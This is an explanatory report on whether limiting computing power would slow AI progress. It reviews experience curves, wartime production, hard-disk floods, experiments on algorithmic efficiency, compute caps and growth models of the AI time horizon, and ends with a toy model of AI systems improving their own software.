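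The two laws nearly tie because they are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, in which case w equals m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of w were close to m/g. They concluded that their database had too few cases of other growth patterns to separate the laws. A later forecasting test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

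Falling costs could also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose cost falls at 20% a year regardless of production. Demand grows at 20% a year for reasons unrelated to price and by a further 1% for every 1% fall in price, so production grows at 40%. Someone who fitted Wright's law to these figures would get a w of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that each doubling of production cuts costs by 29%.

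### The wartime natural experiment

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, reduced both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, with little regard to price. In March 1942 the War Production Board ranked the criteria for placing contracts, putting speed of delivery first and leaving out price. Orders also rose, levelled off and fell during the war, so cumulative production did not simply track the passage of time.

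Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. If the savings had come from economies of scale, the hours should have risen again when output dropped. Across the whole study, monthly output had almost no effect on cost once the researchers accounted for time and cumulative production. This suggests that a cut in output would slow further gains without reversing earlier ones.

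The researchers assembled three sets of data and used each to estimate the equation

change in ln c = −a − b × (change in ln x)

where a is a time trend common to all the products and b is the effect of experience, meaning cumulative production. For unit costs and contract prices, though not for labour hours, the researchers added an estimate of what firms had made before the war.

| Data | Share of cost decline from experience | Share from the time trend |
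|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products, early and late in the war | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 46% | 54% |

In the labour data, each doubling of experience cut hours per unit by about 14%, and hours per unit also fell by about 2% a month regardless of output. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

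The labour result is the most reliable of the three. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, though the margin of error was wide. The results also depend on how much firms had made before the war, but under plausible assumptions the time trend never accounted for more than about 70% of the decline. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when output fell, but Lafond and colleagues did not find this pattern in their larger sample.

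Policy may still be able to affect the part of the decline that follows time. That part includes every improvement unrelated to experience with the product, such as methods borrowed from other industries. Government research also grew very fast during the war, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product. Some of the effect of that research could therefore be in the time trend and some in the share they credit to experience.

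The results are also hard to apply to chips because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while chip makers keep introducing new ones. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study of memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that experience making one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Experience spread strongly between firms in different countries, however, so a cut in one country's production could slow learning elsewhere too.

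A rough calculation shows why the split matters. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown about 49% a year, while sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a policy slowed the growth of cumulative production from 2.5-fold to 1.25-fold a year.

| What drives the gain in performance per dollar | Gain per year after the policy |
|---|---|
| Time alone | 49% |
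| Time and production equally | 28% |
| Production alone | 10% |

The middle row uses the rough wartime split, which may not hold for AI chips. If it does, even a severe cut in production growth would leave more than half of the annual gain.

### Research effort and chip density

A government could also restrict research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The steady pace of Moore's law therefore depended on a very large increase in research effort.

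For the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers worldwide, and divided it by the average income of male American graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. Transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 (with continuous compounding, which doubles it about every two years). Since research effort rose 18-fold without making growth any faster, they conclude that each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. But the fall is only 8-fold if they weight each firm's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and about 350-fold if they apply that method to Intel alone.

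They describe the pattern with a formula:

growth rate of A = α A^(−β) S

A is chip density, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The number β describes how quickly progress gets harder as density rises. Dividing the 7% annual fall in research productivity by the 35% growth in density gives a β of 0.2. Growth can then stay at 35% only if the number of researchers rises by 7% a year. The same formula gives a forecast of what would happen if research stopped growing:

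| Number of researchers | Growth in density at the start | Growth after ten years | Density after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising 7% a year | 35% | 35% | 33x |
| Frozen | 35% | 21% | 14x |
| Halved, then frozen | 17.5% | 13% | 4.5x |
| Cut to zero | 0% | 0% | 1x |

Freezing the number of researchers would slow progress gradually. After ten years, density would be only about two and a half years behind the old trend, because a β of 0.2 is low compared with the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy as a whole. Halving the number of researchers would have an immediate effect and put density nearly six years behind after a decade.

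These forecasts assume that research causes the growth and that half as many researchers produce half as much progress. The historical data can't confirm either assumption, because research effort rose throughout the period and there is no record of what happens when it falls. Firms may have hired more researchers because a growing market could pay for them, and some of that work may have been duplicated or wasted. Bloom and colleagues also test a version in which progress depends on the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4. Halving the number would then reduce growth by about 40% at first. The formula also assumes no delay between research and production, but a cut might take years to affect the chips on sale.

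Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. Chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so a doubling now adds 32 million times as much density as it did then. Measured by the density they add, today's researchers are over a million times as productive as their predecessors. The working paper suggests that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which partly concedes the point. The objection does not affect the forecasts in the table, because they concern the growth rate.

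The study measures only the number of transistors on a chip. This is a larger gap for AI, because it leaves out the specialised circuits and shorter number formats that account for much of the recent improvement in AI chips.

### Hard disks after the 2011 floods

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments might restrict chip making, argues that decades of steady progress are weak evidence that the hardware trend is hard to disrupt, because nobody seriously tried to slow it and governments heavily subsidised research. Accidents provide a partial test, because they suddenly remove production but leave research teams and their knowledge mostly intact.

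The largest recent example comes from the hard disk industry. By early 2011 the cost of storing a given amount of data had been falling for about 30 years, and many people regarded a decline of 30% to 40% a year as a law of nature, according to DSHR's Blog (2017), which covers the economics of data storage. In October 2011 floods in Thailand shut down a large part of the industry. Estimates of the affected share of world manufacturing capacity are a quarter (*Slowing Moore's Law*), 40% (DSHR's Blog) and nearly half (the online backup company Backblaze, which counts every factory that helped to make the disks).

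Disk prices rose at once. According to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*, a three-terabyte disk went from $129 to $349 in two weeks. Disk shipments recovered by September 2012, but prices took longer. Backblaze had paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not pay so little again until September 2013. Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* also reported data showing that retail prices had returned to their earlier level.

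That return left prices well above the old trend. Backblaze's costs had fallen 45% in the two years before January 2011. At that rate it would have paid about 2.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2013. Prices were about two years behind the trend, and they did not then fall faster than before to catch up. *Slowing Moore's Law* checked for such a catch-up by recording the cheapest disks on sale. A dollar bought 20 gigabytes in August 2012 and 33 in August 2014. If prices had fallen 30% a year, the low end of the old range, it would have bought 41 by then.

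Prices did not return to the old rate of decline either:

| Period | Average annual fall in Backblaze's cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| January 2009 to January 2011 | 26% |
| January 2015 to January 2017 | 14% |
| 2017 to November 2022 | 9% |

The last figure comes from Blocks and Files' *Backblaze predicts HDD prices will fall to 1¢/GB by mid-2025*. The slowdown in price declines began in 2010, before the floods, according to a graph on DSHR's Blog based on a review of prices by Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz. By 2014 storage cost more than seven times what it would have if the old trend had continued, but some of that gap would have opened without the floods. The industry was also merging into three manufacturers, which reduced competition, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets.

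The disk case is still evidence that hardware progress depends on more than the passage of time. It also casts some doubt on the expectation that, because its researchers have kept working, an industry will quickly make up for lost production. The evidence for a permanent effect on the rate of progress is much weaker.

### Memory chips and electricity

Memory chips have had similar interruptions. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan stopped production of a resin used to package the chips. Accounts quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law* put the plant's share of world supply at either 60% or more than 90%. The average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. Manufacturers identified other resins within a week, yet the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. The industry analyst Jim Handy attributes how long it lasted to other causes, since a shortage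 had begun before the explosion.

Very brief failures can also cut output. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba factory that made flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives. The factory resumed full operation within two days, but it lost 20% of its output for the quarter, equal to 7.5% of world production. The incident shows how sensitive supply is to accidents, but it provides little evidence about long-run progress.

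*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) compares the cost of storing AI-generated content with the cost of generating it again. It attributes the recent pressure on memory prices to demand from AI companies, which are buying large solid-state drives and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside the processor in an AI chip. Its long-term forecast assumes that current cost trends continue, but it lists this demand and the 2011 floods as examples of shocks that can change those trends.

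A shortage caused by demand has different policy implications from one caused by a flood. High prices limit how much memory each buyer can afford, but they also give manufacturers a reason to build factories. If Wright's law holds, the extra production will eventually make memory cheaper than it would otherwise have been. As of September 2026, it is too early to tell whether memory prices will return to their old trend line or only resume their old rate of decline from a higher level. Hard disk prices took two years just to return to their pre-flood level.

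A shortage of electricity limits how many chips data centres can run, and therefore the computing power in use, but it does not make the chips slower or more expensive to manufacture. It could indirectly slow progress in chips if companies that could not get power bought fewer of them, because manufacturers would then have less production to learn from and less money for research. This indirect effect would be small if companies kept buying chips and stored them until power became available.

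## Experiments on whether better algorithms need more compute

Trend data can't show whether limiting computing power would also slow algorithmic progress, so researchers have begun running experiments that control both the method and the amount of compute. Most of these experiments are small and concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

Researchers need compute to discover a new method, because they have to test it and compare it with existing ones. Developers may then need far more compute before the method is worth using. A limit on compute could prevent the discovery, or allow it but remove most of its value.

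In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method compute-independent if it saves a similar proportion of compute in small and large runs. A compute-dependent method saves little in small runs, or even makes them worse, but saves a lot in large ones. The labels describe the scale at which a method saves compute, which may be very different from the scale at which it was discovered. The saving is measured as the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some level of error and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5x.

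### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. (They first posted their paper in November 2025 and have since revised it. The figures here come from the revised version, though some commentary still cites the old ones.)

They started with ablations. In an ablation, a researcher takes a working system, replaces one part with its older equivalent and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this to a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

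| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeps numbers in the network within a workable range) applied earlier in each layer | 1.87x |
| Newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) | 1.67x |
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44x |
| Newer activation function (a simple formula applied inside each layer) | 1.17x |
| Newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05x |

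Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the switch to Transformers, gives a predicted total of 21.7x. When the researchers compared a modern Transformer directly with the older kind of network, it was only 7.9x more efficient. They suggest that swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed, much as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Including published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76x, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

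The researchers then tested whether the gains grow with scale. The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and was a leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

L − 1.9 = A C^(−α)

Here L is the model's error, C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. The scaling exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, halving the removable error takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM.

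The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the error falls. It was 7.9x at a removable error of 3.4 and 29x at 2.5. The exponents imply that it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. By contrast, a Transformer with its main components returned to their 2017 versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The later improvements that the researchers tested therefore seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

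Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The earlier advice was nearly right for small runs but became less accurate as runs grew. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023, they calculate that the correction improved compute efficiency by 3.7x, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers by 352x, and everything else by 2.6x, for a combined gain of about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have improved efficiency by only about 20x over the whole period, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in ten years.

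These totals depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer tested took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the researchers extended their curves by a factor of about 65,000 to reach 2023. (Grok 4's training run was about 40,000 times larger than that 2023 endpoint.) If the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP are held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter lowers the total from 3,360x to 485x, and widening it by a quarter raises the total to 35,860x. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total across this range, so that conclusion is firmer than the 3,360x estimate.

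The study may even understate the role of scale. It assumes a fixed gain of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Two other studies put the gain at 7x and 20x and found that it grew with compute, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

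### Progress compared with what?

An algorithm's growing advantage over an older one can be mistaken for continued invention. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything else. According to Gundlach and colleagues, their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM of the same period's scale, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. The researchers call this effect of the baseline "reference dependence."

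An estimate such as 3x a year may therefore include some growth that a cap on training runs would stop. A high rate measured against an old method also does not guarantee progress beyond today's methods.

### Tests at two scales

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual methods on nanoGPT, a small public program for training models like GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the error of the unmodified model.

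| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (for word order) | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| These three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The researchers had classed the first three methods as compute-independent. FlashAttention hardly changes the number of operations, but it moves data around the chip less and cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. They had classed the last two, which change attention (the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another), as compute-dependent. Both made the compact model worse and barely changed the larger one's performance.

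The results fit the classification only loosely. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by half when the model doubled in size, so "independent" may be too strong. The compute-dependent methods never showed a benefit by this measure, and the claim that they help at scale comes from other papers. Their figures are also a little inconsistent, because both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified model in the larger test, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's formula. Neither run came near the roughly 600,000 steps that full training of nanoGPT takes.

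Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results for the largest advances. They estimate that the Transformer saved 20x to 50x in compute at the scale of its first tests, and that mixture-of-experts saved 7x to 11x in large models. Josephson, a co-author of the study, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical effect.

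Neither of these studies tested better data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They judged the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newest data cut the compute needed by 12x compared with the oldest, and the newest methods cut it by 3.7x. Changing both together improved efficiency by about 1.57x a year.

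That is roughly half the usual estimate of 3x, and it is the closest figure here to a rate of progress at fixed compute. It is still imperfect, because small models gain more from carefully chosen data than large ones do. Patel and Han think the main achievement of work on methods was to make very large runs possible, by stopping training from breaking down as models and clusters grew. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure that benefit.

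### What it cost to develop 36 innovations

The experiments described so far concern the benefits of a method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was used to discover methods. The study relies on published documents, and Barnett, who works at MIRI, trained no models and limited nobody's compute. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with detailed technical reports, and found the paper that introduced each one. From these papers he estimated the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

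He then counted how many innovations would have fitted within various compute limits. About half used no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half would have fitted on eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The limit on operations and the limit on hardware exclude different innovations. Nine innovations needed almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and can be checked with a brief test. But some of those tests required hardware equivalent to hundreds of H100s. In Barnett's table, seven of the nine innovations known to have needed more than eight H100s are techniques for large-scale distributed training. Developers limited to eight chips would lose these techniques, but would have little use for most of them.

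His count of innovations that fit on eight chips is probably too optimistic about recent work. The table has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the gaps are mostly among those that used the most compute. Of the twelve that used more than 10²² FLOP, only two have a hardware figure, and both exceed the eight-chip limit. Compute use is also rising. For innovations that needed a significant number of operations, total operations grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x), while hardware speed grew 2.14x a year. Of the eight innovations dated to 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the original Transformer paper.

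Barnett's figures omit a good deal of the true cost:

- Published papers rarely report failed experiments and early exploration, which may use more compute than the final tests.
- Later work often has to confirm at a larger scale that a method still helps, and he counts only the first paper.
- Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish most of their methods, and theirs may be the most expensive to develop.

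Each of these makes the recorded compute too low. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it, so they may have used much more than they needed. The growth of 2.5x a year could therefore mean that finding ideas takes increasing amounts of compute, or only that laboratories own more chips.

The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, though their importance differs enormously. Barnett proposes estimating the gain from each one as future work.

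### Cheap discoveries with expensive benefits

Barnett seems to disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about whether compute limits would slow algorithmic progress, but the Transformer shows how both can be right. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at its peak speed could do that many operations in about eleven hours. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, six years later, rival designs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match the Transformer. A strict cap on research hardware in 2017 would therefore not have prevented the discovery, but a cap on training runs would have removed most of its later benefit.

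Experiments that use little compute do not always give the right answer, however. The earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong partly because the researchers who proposed it had used small models. The experiments in the paper that corrected it used about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as those in the Transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method that is better at large scale might do worse than its rivals in small tests, so researchers limited to such tests would reject it.

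Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Tom Davidson, who with colleagues introduced the measure of compute-equivalent gain, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson partly agrees, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. He thinks experiments of that size can reveal which methods will scale, but smaller ones may not.

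*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection, that past methods may have favoured scale because developers expected to keep scaling up and looked for methods that suited large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects a similar shift. None of these studies can test this, because they all examine methods developed while compute was growing fast.

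### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Patel and Han attribute much of the last two years' progress to it, so the studies above have a serious gap in not covering it.

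The largest public experiment comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one hour on one chip) training models on mathematics problems, and fitted each method's results to a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B describes how steeply it improves. A method can improve quickly at first but have a low ceiling, so researchers who compared methods only at low compute would sometimes choose the wrong one. Letting models write longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but led to better final results. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised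 the ceiling of one method from 0.52 to 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues also found a partial way around this problem. For stable methods, they could predict the rest of a run from its early part, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the result at 100,000. However, that prediction covered only a doubling of compute, and their fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because results that early are unreliable. Many of their comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours each. A laboratory with eight of the chips they used, Nvidia's GB200, would need 83 days for one such test and nearly six years for the whole project. With eight H100s, which are slower, it would need longer. A cap that would have allowed half of Barnett's innovations would therefore have made this research very difficult.

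Experiments that use much less compute can also reveal effects of scale. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight post-training methods on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with one method, SimPO, solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54% for models given ordinary training on worked answers. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was ahead, by 86% to 76%. The whole study took about 235 hours of H100 time, or little more than a day on eight chips.

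The reversal may not hold on other tasks. Part of SimPO's lead came from putting its answers in the expected format, and the methods barely differed on general questions at either size. Li tested only one family of models and did not run the best small-scale method, a form of reinforcement learning, at 7 billion parameters.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining error earned higher rewards from the same amount of reinforcement learning. It also projects that as total compute grows, the best split gives a larger share to reinforcement learning. If both results hold at larger scales, a cap on pretraining would also make reinforcement learning less productive. The paper presents the link between pretraining error and reward as a trend within the range it tested, which may not apply to other kinds of training.

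Forethought gives a plausible reason to expect reinforcement learning to depend on scale. Training can reinforce success at a task only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a small model may hardly ever do so. But Forethought found no study that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and regards the question as open.

### What this implies for caps on compute

A cap on the size of training runs would probably stay effective for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply. At the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured in small runs, a hundredfold margin would last about ten years, compared with four at 3x. The 1.57x rate excludes reinforcement learning, which could shorten the period considerably, as could a shift of research towards methods for small runs. A new design as important as the Transformer would also make any such forecast wrong.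 Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they reconstructed, in logarithmic terms, to the Transformer.

Forethought concludes that a firm cap on training runs would reduce the need to restrict algorithmic research. It is more sceptical of letting training runs grow while governments try to hold back new algorithms, because methods that work better at scale become more obvious as runs get larger. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin, which would be hard to hide.

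A cap on the size of training runs does little to limit research if developers keep their chips. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a company owns 100,000 H100s that run at 40% of their peak speed. It could complete a run of the maximum size in about seven hours, or more than three a day. It would lose the benefits that appear only above the cap, but it could test more ideas below the cap than when a single large run occupied the cluster.

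A cap on research hardware would restrict those tests, but Barnett's evidence suggests it would have to be very tight. Eight H100s would have been enough for many past innovations, including the most valuable one. But if his trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and, if it needs a significant number of operations, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might slow research, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the largest models of 2025. How much they would slow it depends on how far researchers could reduce their compute use, which nobody has yet measured.

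## Models of AI progress if computing power grew more slowly

Economists estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress using a research production function, an equation that relates the pace of discovery to researchers, computing power and existing knowledge. They rely on models because nobody has tested the effect by cutting a leading AI company's computing power. They fit the equation to past growth and then change one of the inputs. Their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about whether AI systems that do research could make up for the missing computing power.

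### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues built one of the simplest of these models in November 2025 to forecast the time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model begins with

Y = F(AC)

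Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k A^(1−β) E^λ

E is experimental compute and k is a constant. The number λ describes how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues used nearly the same formula for chip density, with researchers in place of experimental compute.

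Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = k A^(−β) E^λ. More experiments raise this rate and past progress lowers it. Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate g_E. If efficiency grows too fast, ideas get harder more quickly than experiments multiply, and growth slows down. If efficiency grows too slowly, the reverse happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate where the two effects cancel, which is where β g_A = λ g_E, or

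g_A = (λ/β) g_E

To get from there to the time horizon, let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at the rate γ(g_C + g_A), where g_C is the growth rate of training compute. If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) g

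Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant, because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the equation, this is possible only if γ did not change. The coefficient of g is then constant too, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

These are logarithmic growth rates, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. The table shows what the formula gives if λ/β is 1 and γ is 0.45, which are close to the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use.

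| Growth in all compute per year | Long-run growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Growth in time horizon | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4x | 16x | 3.5x | 7 months |
| 2x | 2x | 4x | 1.9x | 13 months |
| 1.49x | 1.49x | 2.2x | 1.4x | 23 months |

The last row describes a developer with a fixed budget, who gains only from better price-performance.

Half of the slowdown in the second row comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiments. If efficiency kept growing 4x a year regardless of compute, the horizon would still double every nine months.

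The table shows long-run rates, which efficiency growth takes time to reach. If λ and β are both 1 and compute growth drops from 4x to 2x a year, about two thirds of the adjustment happens in the first year. If compute instead stops growing altogether, algorithmic progress slows greatly but never stops, even though experimental compute is the only research input in this model. Efficiency still rises 2.4x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.1x in the tenth, and the next tenfold gain takes six and a half years instead of 20 months.

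### The evidence for the model and its forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part of the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Methods barely change within a family, so if γ is constant, a graph of horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated horizons for Qwen from benchmark scores.

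With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its larger models on too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised that share to 95%. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

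This is reasonable evidence that training compute affects the horizon in a regular way, although it comes from only two model families. It is not evidence for the second equation, because comparing models built with the same methods cannot show what researchers needed in order to improve those methods. The claim that less experimental compute would slow algorithmic progress is still an assumption.

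Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that price-performance would improve as it had since 2018. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

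Whitfill and colleagues also tried other assumptions:

- **Researchers matter too.** If progress also depends on staff, who keep increasing by 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.
- **Returns to compute diminish.** If the flattening in the test was real, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The slowdown in this forecast has commercial causes. If the model is right, a policy that slowed compute growth by the same amount would cause a longer delay if it began in 2027 than in 2029, because it would take effect earlier on the path to each milestone.

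### Faster progress since 2023

Later measurements do not fit the model easily. In January 2026 METR published results from an updated set of tasks, which, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, show the horizon doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. That is an increase of about half in the growth rate. The true change could be smaller, because the 95% confidence intervals almost touch, or larger, because the full period includes the recent years.

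The model can explain this only if the growth rate of compute also rose by half. OpenAI's research compute had been growing about 3.3x a year, nearly the same rate as the horizon, so it would have had to grow about 6x a year since 2023.

There is little sign of such a jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3x a year, and Epoch AI's sales figures show growth slowing after 2023. Growth in OpenAI's research compute may still have accelerated, since one company can grow faster than the industry and there is little public data on training compute after 2024. But Whitfill and colleagues used a projection in which OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until 2028. If OpenAI has since made larger plans, the slowdown they forecast will come later, but chips planned for later years cannot explain progress that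 METR had already measured.

Faster hiring does not seem to explain the acceleration either. In the version of the model that includes researchers, raising staff growth from 1.6x to 2.4x a year would account for less than a fifth of it. Better data and reinforcement learning are more likely causes, but the model does not represent them separately. If they have made each unit of compute more productive, γ has risen, and the forecast delays are too long. Slower compute growth could still delay progress, as the model forecasts, because a new source of progress does not show that compute has stopped mattering.

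### AI researchers on fixed hardware

The main objection to the forecast is that it leaves out AI systems that do research. Experimental compute is the only research input in the basic model, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do every part of an AI researcher's job. Better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, and they would improve the software further. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would accelerate without new hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

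Its toy example starts with enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first three doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. Mathematically, efficiency would then become infinite after eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop the process first.

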